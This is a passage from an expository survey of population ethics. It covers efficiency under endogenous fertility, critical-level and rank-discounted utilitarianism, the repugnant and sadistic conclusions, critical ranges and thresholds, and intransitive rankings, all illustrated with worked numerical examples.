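In an earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency and Endogenous Fertility* (2014), Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez explain why this conflict is more serious than the usual one between efficiency and fairness. With a fixed population, some Pareto-efficient allocations are exploitative, but there are usually others that respect people's rights. When parents choose how many children to have, there may be no A-efficient allocation that respects those rights. This is because A-dominance ignores how well off the newcomers are, so parents can always gain by adding people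 who get less.

They use Millian efficiency instead. A symmetric allocation is Millian efficient if no other symmetric allocation makes some generation better off without making any worse off. The name comes from older work on optimal population, in which a "Millian" planner weights each generation equally whatever its size, while a "Benthamite" planner gives larger generations more weight.

The allocation in which the children keep their earnings is Millian efficient. A symmetric allocation could make the parent better off only by giving every child less than 15. The improvement that left a few youngest children with debts is ruled out because it treats siblings differently.

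Pérez-Nievas and colleagues also derive this restriction from P-efficiency, which addresses the concern that it assumes the fairness it is meant to protect. They let the utility of an unborn child depend on how well off her living siblings are, instead of fixing it. For example, it could equal the lowest or the average utility among those siblings. Adding a child who would be worse off than her siblings then doesn't count as an improvement. Under some technical conditions, the symmetric P-efficient allocations are exactly the Millian-efficient ones, whether we identify people by birth order or birth date. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues present these utilities as ethical principles about when to add people, not as guesses about what the unborn would prefer.

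### Do children have too many rights?

In *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt argue that fertility can be inefficiently low because parents pay to raise children but have no claim on their children's income. If parents could take part of that income, they would have more children, which gives an economic reason for policies that encourage births.

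Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, disputes this conclusion. He treats the utility assigned to an unborn person as the minimum she would need, if born, for her birth not to make society worse. He assumes that this minimum is at least as high as the utility of the worst-off living member of her generation. Under this assumption, having more children and giving them less than everyone else their age is not a P-improvement, so the argument that fertility is too low fails.

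He finds that many market outcomes in which children keep their earnings are P-efficient, and that governments need to change children's rights only when the economy accumulates too much capital. This problem can't arise if, in the long run, raising a child costs more than the present value of her future wages. To check this condition roughly, he assumes that wages make up 60 per cent of income, that spending on children takes 25 per cent, and that a generation lasts 25 years. With 2 per cent annual growth, each unit spent on children leads to about 3.9 units of wages in the next generation. The same unit invested at 6 per cent would grow to about 4.3, so the condition holds. With growth of 2.5 per cent, wages rise to about 4.4 units and the condition fails. The economy could still be efficient, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

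In ordinary state pensions, workers pay for the retired. Pérez-Nievas finds that if a person's pension doesn't depend on how many children she has, parents have too few children, even by his definition of efficiency, because they bear the cost of raising future contributors while everyone shares the benefit.

The disagreement about children's rights is mostly about ethics. Children's rights prevent improvements if adding a person is good whenever existing people benefit, but usually not if newcomers must do at least as well as the worst-off of their contemporaries. The second view is more plausible as a protection for children, but it can also reject adding people whose lives would be well worth living. If everyone else in a generation had a welfare level of 90, adding a person at 80 would not count as an improvement, even if her parents were delighted and nobody else was affected.

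### Does the solution depend on everyone being alike?

Sakamoto objects that applied models of this kind avoid the Pareto principle's problems by assuming them away. They commonly give parents and children the same utility function and discount rate, reduce consumption to a single good, and restrict how consumption and investment can change over time. These assumptions ensure that efficient allocations exist, but Sakamoto thinks they are furthest from the spirit of the Pareto principle, which is supposed to respect many different preferences.

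The objection applies well to the results about Millian efficiency. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues assume that people in the same generation have identical preferences and abilities, which makes equal treatment a natural requirement. They suggest extending the definition to a varied population by requiring equal treatment only for people with the same characteristics. But if the population is varied enough, few people would be alike in every relevant way.

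It applies less well to the existence of A-efficient allocations. The proof holds even if everyone has different preferences, and it requires only that a first generation is alive in every allocation and that a single allocation has the highest total. Identical preferences also would not prevent cycles by themselves. In the eight-state example, the cycle would remain even if all four people had the same preference for a higher level of well-being.

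If we add a founder who exists in all eight states to that example, the result depends on her preferences. If she cares only about the total well-being of the four possible people, she prefers the four states where all these people exist, because their total is higher. Every removal would make her worse off, so narrow dominance no longer favours any removal, and those four states are all A-efficient. If she cares only about average well-being, she is indifferent between all eight states, because the average is 4 in each. Narrow dominance then ranks the states in a cycle as before, and none of them is A-efficient.

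## Giving a value to not existing

The cycles in the earlier sections arise because a person who drops out of a state has no loss to weigh against other people's gains. If we replace every ∅ with a number, each possible person has a level in every state. Pareto improvements then can't form a cycle, just as they can't among a fixed group of people.

In the eight-state example, if never existing has a value of 0, the four additions are still improvements but the removals are not, because the person removed falls from 7 to 0. With a value of 8, the removals are improvements and the additions are not. With a value of 4, the Pareto principle does not rank any state against its neighbours, because a person loses both when she is added at level 1 and when she is removed at level 7.

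The number assigned to not existing could measure how good or bad never existing is for the person herself, or how her absence affects the value of the world. Many philosophers deny that the first measure makes sense.

### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

Fay has a level of 2 under the colony's plan v and doesn't exist under plan u. The argument that existing can't be better for her goes like this:

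1. Suppose that existing is better for Fay than never existing.
2. If one outcome is better for someone than another, the other is worse for her.
3. So if the colony chose plan u, that would be worse for Fay.
4. But under plan u there is no Fay, so there is no one for whom it is worse.
5. So existing is not better for Fay than never existing.

A parallel argument implies that existing can't be worse for someone either, even if her life would contain nothing but pain.

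Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, accept the conclusion. They hold that we can compare how good two states are for a person only if she is alive in both. Someone who survives a dangerous illness does gain, because the cure lengthens a life that exists either way. They can still call a life worth living, because they compare it with a life without any experiences. A life exactly as good as that is neutral, and they set its level at zero. They would assign this level to someone unconscious from birth to death, but no level to someone who never exists.

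Some philosophers reply that step 3 doesn't follow. If the colony chooses plan v, Fay exists, and it is then true that v is better for her than u. If it chooses u, nothing is better or worse for Fay, because she never exists. So existing can be better for her even though never existing would not have been worse for her. They support this by pointing to what people want for the sake of someone they love. For example, parents whose child suffers terribly may wish, for her sake, that she had never been born, and the wish seems to make sense.

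This answers the argument but doesn't help much with choosing a policy. Under v, existing is a benefit to Fay and nothing is true about what is good for Emil. Under u, it is the other way round. A government choosing between plans needs a ranking that stays the same whichever one it picks.

Another reply is that someone who never exists has nothing good or bad in her life, so her level of well-being must be zero, which would supply the missing number. But a child who was never conceived has no height, rather than a height of zero, and the same seems true of well-being. The reply also implies that Fay is worse off under u, so its defenders still have to explain who is worse off.

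The philosopher Melinda Roberts tries to avoid cycles without counting absence as a loss. According to Campbell and Torpman's summary in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), she holds that a choice can make things morally worse only if it makes them worse for someone who does or will exist. She argues that this view is compatible with transitivity, and with the claim that of any two states, either one is better or they are equally good.

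If we apply the idea to one pair of states at a time, (5, 5) and (6, 5) are both exactly as good as (∅, 5). By transitivity they are then equally good, but by strong Pareto (6, 5) is better, as in Broome's three-state argument. A defender could say that (5, 5) is worse than (∅, 5) because person 1 could have had 6. But then the ranking of two states depends on whether a third state is available, as it does on Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View.

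### Letting each person set the level

If comparisons with never existing make sense, we still need to determine the utility of never existing. P-efficiency, the definition of efficiency that requires this utility, does not specify its value. One answer is to use each person's own preferences, so that never existing has the same utility for her as a life that would leave her indifferent between existing and not.

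Sakamoto objects that we can't know the preferences of people who are not yet born. A planner could imagine preferences they might have, give each a probability and take the average. But every unborn person would then get the same number, so the planner would in effect have chosen an objective value for not existing, and no individual's preference would make any difference.

Sakamoto's other objection is about well-off people who wish they didn't exist. Suppose Ann would be at level 9, but would rather not exist unless she could have more than 10. Ben would be at level 1 and would be glad to exist at anything above 0. If only Ben exists instead of only Ann, Ann has the equivalent of 10 instead of 9, and Ben has 1 instead of the equivalent of 0. Both gain, so the Pareto principle favours replacing a rich person with a poor one. Sakamoto adds that if we repeated this, we would end up preferring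 a society of poor people who barely wish to exist to one of rich people who would rather not exist.

This objection is less damaging if the levels measure how well people's lives go by their own standards. Ann's life is then worse for her than no life, and it would be strange to call her well off. The objection is strong if wealth, health or some other objective standard also counts towards well-being.

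Sakamoto concludes that this approach's concept of efficiency is also almost useless for determining the best population size. Suppose a colony has 12 units of food, and each possible colonist would be glad to exist with anything over 2 units. It is Pareto-efficient for one colonist to have all the food, or for two, three, four or five to share it equally. In each case, adding someone would take food from the others, and removing someone would make that person worse off.

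### A critical level

We can instead ask what a person's existence adds to the value of the world, and leave open whether it benefits her. Under critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson introduced in 1984, the value of a state is the sum of

(well-being − c)

over everyone who exists in it. The number c is the critical level. Adding someone above c improves a state if nobody else is affected, and adding someone below c makes it worse. People who never exist contribute nothing to the sum. If c is zero, the level of a neutral life, the formula is total utilitarianism.

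Every state gets a single number, so the ranking is complete and transitive and can't contain a cycle. In the eight-state example, the levels add up to 16 in each state with four people and to 12 in each state with three, so the values are 16 − 4c and 12 − 3c.

| Critical level | Value with four people | Value with three people | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 | Four people |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Four people |
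| 4 | 0 | 0 | Equally good |
| 6 | −8 | −6 | Three people |

If c is below 4, we accept every addition and reject every removal. If c is above 4, we do the opposite, and if it is exactly 4, all eight states are equally good. This is because the average level is 4 in every state, and an extra person at that level improves the world only if the critical level c is below 4. The colony's three plans tie whatever c is, since each has a value of 3 − 2c.

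Treating 4 as the value of never existing for each person left neighbouring states unranked, whereas a critical level of 4 makes them equally good. Unlike the Pareto principle, the formula weighs one person's loss against other people's gains, so it requires us to compare well-being between people.

We can also give priority to the worse off by transforming each level before adding them up. For instance, if we use the square root of each level and of c, the turning point falls from 4 to about 3.1.

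Blackorby and colleagues explain why a positive critical level is not a reason to end anybody's life. Suppose c is 2, and two people have lifetime levels of 4 and 1. The value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If the second person had never existed, the value would have been 2, but killing her would not remove her from the sum. If dying early reduced her lifetime level to 0, the value would fall to 0, so killing her would make the world worse.

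They also report that rankings of this general form, with or without a transformation, are the only ones that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, the existence of a critical level for at least one population, and existence independence. Continuity means that tiny changes in well-being don't cause jumps in the ranking. Existence independence means that people who are equally well off in both states don't affect how we rank the states, much like the union axiom of Rusonik and Gilboa.

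### People born at different times

In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) derived critical-level principles in a model where the number of people and their birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime well-being can vary between states. They assume only that we can ignore the dead, which is weaker than assuming that we can ignore everyone a choice doesn't affect. Under this axiom, called independence of the utilities of the dead, if someone's life is over, and she had the same birth date, length of life and lifetime well-being in both states, her level of well-being should not affect how we rank the states.

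The axiom still allows the past to matter for people who are alive. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, point out that a policy may determine whether someone dies in one period or lives into the next. To judge the effect on her lifetime well-being, we need to count the years she has already lived.

By itself, the axiom is weak. It applies only when everyone whom the choice could affect is born after the others have died, so it has no effect if every generation overlaps with the next. It becomes powerful when combined with an intertemporal version of strong Pareto, under which two states are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime level in both, even if birth dates differ. The 2005 proof, which is for a fixed population, relies on moving people through time:

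1. Suppose that a policy affects Ann and Ben but not Cara, who is alive at the same time.
2. By strong Pareto, we can move Ann and Ben's lives several centuries later without changing how good any state is, provided their lifetime levels stay the same.
3. Cara is now dead before they are born, so her level can't affect the ranking.
4. The ranking is the same as before the move, so her level couldn't have affected it then either.

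We can therefore ignore anyone a choice doesn't affect, living or dead. If we also assume anonymity and continuity, we must rank states by adding up people's levels of wellbeing, perhaps after transforming them. If the number of people can also vary, the sum includes a critical level.

The same version of strong Pareto rules out discounting well-being by date of birth. Suppose each generation counts for half as much as the one before. Ann contributes 8 if she is born in the first generation with a well-being level of 8, but only 5 if she is born in the second with a level of 10. Discounting then ranks the earlier birth higher, although Ann is worse off and nobody gains.

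One objection is that a child born a generation later would not be Ann. Blackorby and colleagues reply that the same child can be born a few weeks or months earlier or later, because pregnancies vary in length, and that this is enough for their results. For anyone who thinks a different birth date always means a different person, they suggest replacing strong Pareto and anonymity with a single condition that compares lists of levels regardless of whose they are, as Suppes dominance does.

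Some people defend discounting as a way to protect the present generation from excessive sacrifices. Blackorby and colleagues show that it can have the opposite effect. Three people are born one after another, and there are two policies:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Total with each generation counting half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policy | 28 | 4 | 44 | 76 | 41 |
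| Equal policy | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 42 |

Discounting changes the better policy from the unequal one, which gives the first person 28, to the equal one, which gives her 24. One suggestion for limiting what the present generation must give up is to set a minimum level for that generation directly.

### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better even though everyone's life in it is barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, so 1,001 billion people at level 1 would be better by that standard.

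A critical level of 10 avoids this, because each person at level 1 contributes −9, so adding more of them lowers the total. But ten billion people at level 100 have a value of 900 billion, so 901 billion people at level 11, who contribute 1 each, would be better. Sakamoto calls this the weak repugnant conclusion. Whether it is repugnant depends on what a life at level 11 is like. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), he acknowledges that it may not seem very repugnant if the critical level is high enough.

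Raising the critical level creates another problem, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. Adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 10, adding one person at −5 reduces the value of the world by 15, while adding sixteen people at level 9, whose lives are all worth living, reduces it by 16. For any population of suffering people, however large and however badly off, a large enough population at level 9 would be worse. Economists call this the very sadistic conclusion.

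If the critical level is very high, even wonderful lives below it make the world worse. If c is 80, a billion people at level 79 are worse than a single person at 80. Sakamoto argues that a medium level doesn't solve the problem, because one person slightly above it would still be better than a vast population exactly at it.

Perhaps we could return to something closer to the Pareto principle, and say only that adding a person with a life worth living is an improvement if it affects nobody else. The philosopher Richard Sikora proposed this in 1978 under the name "Pareto plus". It seems modest, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion:

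1. Start with ten people at level 100.
2. Add a thousand people at level 1. By Pareto plus, this is an improvement.
3. Share the total of 2,000 equally among the 1,010 people, so that each has about 1.98. If equality is at least as good as inequality with the same total, this is no worse.
4. Raise everyone to 2, which is better for them all.

By transitivity, 1,010 people at level 2 are better than ten people at 100, and the same argument works for any other levels above zero. Blackorby and colleagues therefore reject Pareto plus. They also doubt that it is a Pareto principle, since treating the addition as a gain for the new person seems to assume that people who don't exist have interests. They replace it with a counterpart for bad lives, under which adding someone with a life *not* worth living makes things worse if nobody else is affected.

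Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Michael Huemer, accept the repugnant conclusion instead. They can set the critical level at zero, which avoids the sadistic conclusion and satisfies Pareto plus. In the eight-state example, they would accept all the additions.

### The same dilemma in other theories

The choice between these conclusions is not peculiar to critical levels. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, consider all theories that give a population of n people, each at level a, the value

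f(n) × (a − γ),

where γ is a fixed reference level and f(n) is positive and never falls as the population grows. Total utilitarianism is the case where f(n) is n and γ is zero. Average utilitarianism has the same γ, but f(n) is always 1. Theories between the two treat small populations much like the total view and large ones much like the average view.

They prove that such theories can't avoid both conclusions, given an assumption about unequal populations. The assumption is that if we add enough people at one level to a fixed group, the result is almost exactly as good as if everyone were at that level. There are three possibilities:

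- If γ is above zero, the theory implies the sadistic conclusion, because lives between zero and γ make the world worse.
- If γ is zero or less and f(n) grows without limit, the theory implies the repugnant conclusion, because numbers can make up for any fall in quality.
- If γ is zero or less and f(n) has an upper limit, the theory implies the sadistic conclusion, because in a large population an extra life matters mainly through its effect on the average.

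Average utilitarianism is an example of the last case. If a million people are at level 50, adding one person at −5 lowers the average by about 0.00006, while adding ten people at level 40 lowers it by about 0.0001. On this view, it is therefore better to add the person with the bad life.

Asheim and Cato extend the dilemma in *The dilemma between repugnancy and sadism extends beyond Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, forthcoming in *Economics & Philosophy*.

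A few theories avoid the problem by violating the assumption about unequal populations. One is geometrism, which the philosopher Ted Sider described in 1991. When all levels are positive, it gives the best-off person full weight and each person after that a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Extra people at low levels add almost nothing, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, and adding a good life never makes the world worse. But the theory favours inequality: if the fraction is one half, two people at 8 and 0 have a value of 8, while two people at 4 have a value of only 6.

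Another proposed solution is to judge a population only by its worst-off member and its size, with a limit on how much size can matter. This violates strong Pareto, since a gain to anyone except the worst-off person makes no difference.

### Giving most weight to the worst off

Asheim and Zuber proposed rank-discounted utilitarianism in 2014. It also gives people different weights, but it gives the most weight to the worst off. We list everyone from the lowest level to the highest, subtract a reference level γ from each, and multiply the results by β, β², β³ and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. The value of the state is the sum.

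Suppose β is one half and γ is zero, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their sum is always less than 1, so a population at level 1 has a value below 1, however large it is. Ten people at level 100 have a value of about 99.9, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the very sadistic conclusion, because a population of good lives always has a positive value and a population of bad lives a negative one. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022), which concerns public ethics during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that the theory may be attractive for these reasons.

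It doesn't avoid the ordinary sadistic conclusion, as Bossert and colleagues point out. Adding one person at −1 to the ten people at level 100 reduces the value to about 49. Adding ten people at level 1 instead reduces it to about 1, because the newcomers get the ten largest weights. By this measure, adding the one bad life is therefore much better than adding the ten people at level 1.

In the eight-state example, the states with three people have a value of 2.75 and those with four people about 2.31, so we accept the removals and reject the additions. With β at 0.9, the values are about 9.4 and 11.6, so we accept the additions and reject the removals. The theory always avoids cycles, but its ranking of the states depends on how much extra weight we give the worse off, even with γ fixed at zero.

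It also violates independence of the utilities of the dead. Suppose Ann can either live alone at level 6 or have a child, in which case she will be at 8 and the child at 5. One other person has ever lived, and she died long ago. With β at one half and γ at zero, the values are:

| Level of the person who died | Ann has no child | Ann has a child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 28 | 17 |

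Whether it is better for Ann to have a child depends on how well the dead person's life went. If that life was excellent, adding a child whose life is worse reduces the weight the excellent life receives. This seems a serious fault in a theory meant to guide decisions about future generations, since we know little about how well most people in the past lived.

### Letting parents decide

The theories above leave the planner to decide how much well-being to give up for a larger population. Piacquadio, in *Intergenerational Population Ethics*, proposes using parents' preferences about how many children to have. In the 2025 version, which appears in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Demographic Economics*, he defers to parents on the trade-off between the number of children and their quality of life "under conditions of equality".

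For example, suppose everyone would be equally well off within each of two futures, but families would be small and rich in the first and large and poorer in the second. If parents prefer the small families, that counts in favour of the first future. Equality within each future matters because parents who could choose any distribution might have many children and leave most of them very little, which was the problem with A-efficiency. Piacquadio combines respect for parents' preferences with equity between generations and argues that his criteria resolve the dilemmas of total and average utilitarianism.

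Parents seem better placed than a planner to make this choice, and many of them, unlike the unborn, can be asked. But their preferences may reflect the cost of housing or what their neighbours expect, and it is not obvious why either should affect how good it is for another person to exist. The criteria also generalise discounted utilitarianism, so they include rankings that give less weight to people born later. Anyone who accepts the intertemporal version of strong Pareto would have to reject these rankings.

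## Leaving populations unranked or accepting cycles

Critical-level theories remove the cycles by setting how good a life must be before adding it improves the world, but every level has some unwelcome consequence. We can avoid choosing a level either by leaving some states unranked or by keeping all the comparisons that form a cycle and accepting that sometimes no state is best.

### Comparing only states with the same people

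The simplest incomplete ranking applies the Pareto principle only when two states have exactly the same members. It can't form cycles, because any chain of improvements stays within one fixed group. It also ranks very little. In the eight-state example, only states 2, 4, 6 and 8 have the same members, and between any two of them some people gain and others lose. A policy that made everyone alive twice as well off would be unranked against doing nothing if it led to even one different person being conceived.

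Sakamoto proves a theorem that limits how far we can extend such a ranking. It covers rankings that meet three conditions:

- Acyclicity.
- Weak anonymity: renaming the people in both states in the same way doesn't change how the states compare.
- Ordinal non-comparability: only the order of each person's own levels matters, so replacing Ann's 1, 2 and 3 with 10, 50 and 51 changes nothing.

Under these conditions, everyone has a kind of veto. The argument goes like this:

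1. Suppose the ranking accepts one change that removes Ann and benefits everyone else in her group. Since only the order of levels matters, it must accept every such removal of Ann, however good her life would have been and however small the others' gains.
2. By weak anonymity, it must also accept every such removal of anyone else in the group.
3. By the same reasoning, if it accepts one addition that benefits everyone else, it must accept them all.
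4. If it accepted both, it would accept every step of a cycle like the eight-state example. So it must reject all the removals or all the additions.

Sakamoto concludes that such a ranking can't decide between states even when nearly everyone favours the same one. The theorem does allow a planner to accept every addition or every removal, but not just some of them. A planner who accepts additions must add a person whose life is pure misery whenever everybody else gains a penny, because the order of someone's levels of well-being doesn't show which levels are miserable. Most planners would reject both sorts of change, so they still couldn't decide between most states. To accept some additions and reject others, they need a measure of well-being that means the same thing for different people.

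### A range of critical levels

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, used such numbers to build incomplete rankings from a suggestion of Parfit's. Instead of one critical level, the planner chooses a range of them, C. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, calls this critical-band utilitarianism and states it as follows. State A, with levels a₁, …, aₙ, is at least as good as state B, with levels b₁, …, bₘ, if and only if

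Σ(aᵢ − c) ≥ Σ(bᵢ − c) for every c in C.

A is better than B if it does at least as well at every level in the range and better at one or more.

In the eight-state example, the larger population leads by 4 − c.

| Range | Lead of the four-person states at the bottom | Lead at the top | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 | Four people are better |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | −1 | Unranked |
| 5 to 7 | −1 | −3 | Three people are better |

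No range can produce a cycle. If A does at least as well as B at every level c in the range, and B does at least as well as C at every level, then A does at least as well as C at every level. When two states have the same number of people, c cancels out and the state with the higher total is better, so Clare should still wait for the healthier child.

A range softens the repugnant and sadistic conclusions but doesn't remove them. Suppose it runs from 0 to 5. If c is 0, 501 billion people at level 2 are better than ten billion people at level 100, but if c is 5, they are much worse. The two populations are unranked, so the vast population with poor lives is not worse. Nebel calls this the weak repugnant conclusion, though Sakamoto uses that name for something else. Similarly, adding one person at −1 is not worse than adding ten people at 1, because the first lowers the total by 1 to 6, while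 the second changes it by anywhere from +10 to −40, depending on c. Raising the bottom of the range to 3 makes the ten billion people better than any population at level 2, but it also makes adding one person at −1 better than adding a hundred people at 2, which is the full sadistic conclusion.

### Thresholds

A range is one way of requiring a clear margin before ranking populations of different sizes. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) describes a wider family of such rules. The planner chooses a single critical level, and one state is at least as good as another only if its critical-level total is ahead by a threshold amount, which can depend on how much the two populations differ in size. The planner also chooses whether the lead must exceed the threshold or only reach it. Populations of the same size need no margin and are compared by their totals alone.

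A threshold proportional to the difference in population size is equivalent to a critical range. For example, a range from 3 to 5 is equivalent to a critical level of 4 with a threshold of 1 for each extra person. At that level, all eight of Sakamoto's states have a value of zero, so none exceeds another by the required amount.

Bossert and colleagues also study constant thresholds, which stay the same however much two populations differ in size. As far as they know, nobody had examined these before. Suppose the critical level is 2 and people are added at level 3, with nobody else affected. With a proportional threshold of 2 per person, adding them is never an improvement, because each contributes 1 to the total and raises the threshold by 2. With a constant threshold of 100, adding one such person leaves the two states unranked, but adding a hundred reaches the threshold and makes the world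 better.

Under a constant threshold, therefore, a single birth is too small a change to determine which population is better, but a large change in population can be enough. This seems sensible for public policy. But it defeats part of the purpose of the range, because in the same example, for any population at level 100, a large enough population at level 3 would be better. The proportional threshold would leave the two unranked.

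### When neutral additions cancel harms

A critical range fits the intuition of neutrality, because adding a person inside it makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome's main objection is that this neutrality is greedy and can cancel out harms to others. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out the objection with four states, assuming that levels 1 and 3 are both inside the range:

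| Person | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cain | ∅ | 1 | 3 | ∅ |

1. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal.
2. A is neither better than C nor equally good. Otherwise A would be better than B, which differs from A only by a neutral addition.
3. A is better than D, because Eve is better off.
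4. C is not better than A. Otherwise C would be better than D, which differs from C only by the absence of a neutral addition.

So A and C are unranked. Yet moving from A to C harms Eve, and the only other change is adding Cain, which was supposed to be neutral. The problem is worse with larger numbers. If A contains Adam at 30 and Eve at 40, and C contains both of them and a hundred other people, all at 3, the two states are still unranked when c ranges from 1 to 3. C has the higher total when c is 1 (204 to 68), and A has the higher total when c is 3 (64 to 0). Broome applies the point to global warming, which will harm a great many people but also cause many others to exist. He finds it incredible that these births could stop it from being bad overall.

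Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two meanings. A neutral change might leave the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case combining it with a harm should make things worse. Or it might only make the world neither better nor worse, which allows the new state to be incommensurable with the old one. The intuition requires only the second meaning, and there is no reason to expect changes that are neutral in this sense to preserve the effects of harms or benefits that accompany them. He adds that Broome's own theory, on which there is one neutral level but its location is vague, has the same problem. It would often make it indeterminate whether global warming is bad overall, which is hardly more credible than saying that global warming is incommensurable with the alternative.

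This reply shows that the range is consistent, but it gives up much of what made neutrality attractive. People who think that creating lives is neutral usually hope to judge a climate policy without counting births, which they can't do if births can cancel harms.

Treating the addition of people as neutral can also cancel out benefits to existing people. The comments on an online post, *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, include an argument by Tomi Francis. Suppose a change makes a hundred existing people slightly better off and adds ten billion happy people. A second change returns the hundred to their original level but greatly benefits the ten billion. If both changes are improvements, so is their combined effect, which is to add ten billion happy people and leave everyone else as they were. Someone who thinks this addition is neutral has to deny that one of the two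 changes is an improvement. The obvious one to reject is the first, even though it benefits all the existing people and everyone it adds is happy.

### Why would an extra life be hard to compare?

Broome also objects that it is arbitrary to treat an extra life as incommensurable with its absence. He contrasts this case with Sartre's example of a student who must either fight in the war or stay with his mother. The student's options may be hard to rank because they involve different values, such as patriotism and love. A larger population, by contrast, seems only to contain more of the same value.

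Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. Nebel argues that this is possible only if each is better than the other in some way, and that adding a good life doesn't seem to make the world worse in any way. In the eight-state example, the move from state 3 to state 2 benefits three people and adds a fourth at level 1. If that life is worth living, state 2 is not worse in any way, so by this test the two states can't be on a par. A range of critical levels from 3 to 5 still leaves them unranked. A defender of the range could say that each critical level is a separate respect in which a population can be good. Nebel thinks this is no better than saying that a president is better in one respect because a certain pundit prefers her.

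Rabinowicz defends the range by defining one thing as better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things as on a par if we may prefer either. The incomplete ranking then includes only the comparisons shared by all permissible preferences, much as a critical range gives only the comparisons shared by all its levels. Whether this answers Nebel depends on why it would be permissible to prefer the world without the extra person when her life would be good and nobody else would be affected.

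Broome also objects that the boundaries of the range must be vague, which leaves no room for levels clearly inside it. He assumes that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than a second, it is also indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz answers with a counterexample from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is a better speaker, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts toward being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but the other is clearly not better. Nebel also thinks Broome's objection fails.

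### The mere addition paradox

The range also offers one answer to the mere addition paradox, which Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, traces back to an article he published in 1982. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, uses a version that forms a cycle. Here it is with numbers:

| Population | Ten people | A thousand other people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | ∅ |
| A+ | 101 | 1 |
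| Z | 2 | 2 |

- A+ seems better than A, because the ten people gain and the thousand others have lives worth living.
- Z seems better than A+, because it has the same people, complete equality, and a higher total (2,020 against 2,010).
- A seems better than Z, because everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in Z has a life barely worth living.

A critical range from 0 to 5 supports only the second judgment and leaves A unranked against both other populations. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion rejects the third judgment. Temkin questions transitivity, which allows us to keep all three judgments.

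Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, contrasts two ways of thinking about value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good a state is depends only on what the state is like, and we can represent its value by a number or a range of numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on what we compare the state with. When we compare A with A+, we may care mainly about the ten people who exist in both. Everyone in A+ also exists in Z, and vice versa, so equality and total well-being may matter more when we compare those two. Since the comparisons use different factors, we have no reason to expect their results to form a consistent ranking.

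Temkin points out that the Pareto principle, as people usually understand it, is already comparative in this sense because it applies to only some pairs of states. People's identities can also affect how the same two distributions compare. Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) gives an example with two equally well-off groups. We could add two more groups at a somewhat lower level and leave the original two unchanged. Or we could reach the same distribution by moving one of the original groups down to the lower level and putting a new group in its place. Someone who cares about effects on particular people would object only to the second change.

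Horta traces the idea to Parfit's 1984 claim that the inequality in A+ is not bad if it arises only because extra people exist. By 1996, Parfit had withdrawn this, saying he should not have claimed that the badness of the inequality could depend on how it came about. His withdrawal removes one argument for the comparative view, but it doesn't affect the colony's cycle, which has nothing to do with inequality.

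The philosopher Alastair Norcross objects more directly to the person-affecting principle in Temkin's argument, roughly the claim that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. He finds the principle plausible in general but argues that it fails in exactly the cases where Temkin needs it. Clare's choice supports this objection, because the principle has to rank outcomes with different people to produce a cycle, and in her case it would imply that having the less healthy child is no worse than waiting.

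### Cycles among states with fixed values

Rejecting the comparative view alone would not rule out cycles. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz shows that cycles can arise even if the value of each state stays the same in every comparison. In an example he borrows, one object is "more ertnog" (an invented term) than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier.

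| Object | Height (inches) | Mass (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the heights are close and the first object is heavier. But C is more ertnog than A, because it is two inches taller. Each object's height and mass stay the same across all three comparisons.

We can similarly rank populations by total well-being when their averages are close, and by average well-being otherwise. Suppose averages within 50 of each other count as close. Then a population of ten thousand at level 60 is better than one of a thousand at 100, and a hundred thousand at 20 is better than ten thousand at 60. But a thousand at 100 is better than a hundred thousand at 20.

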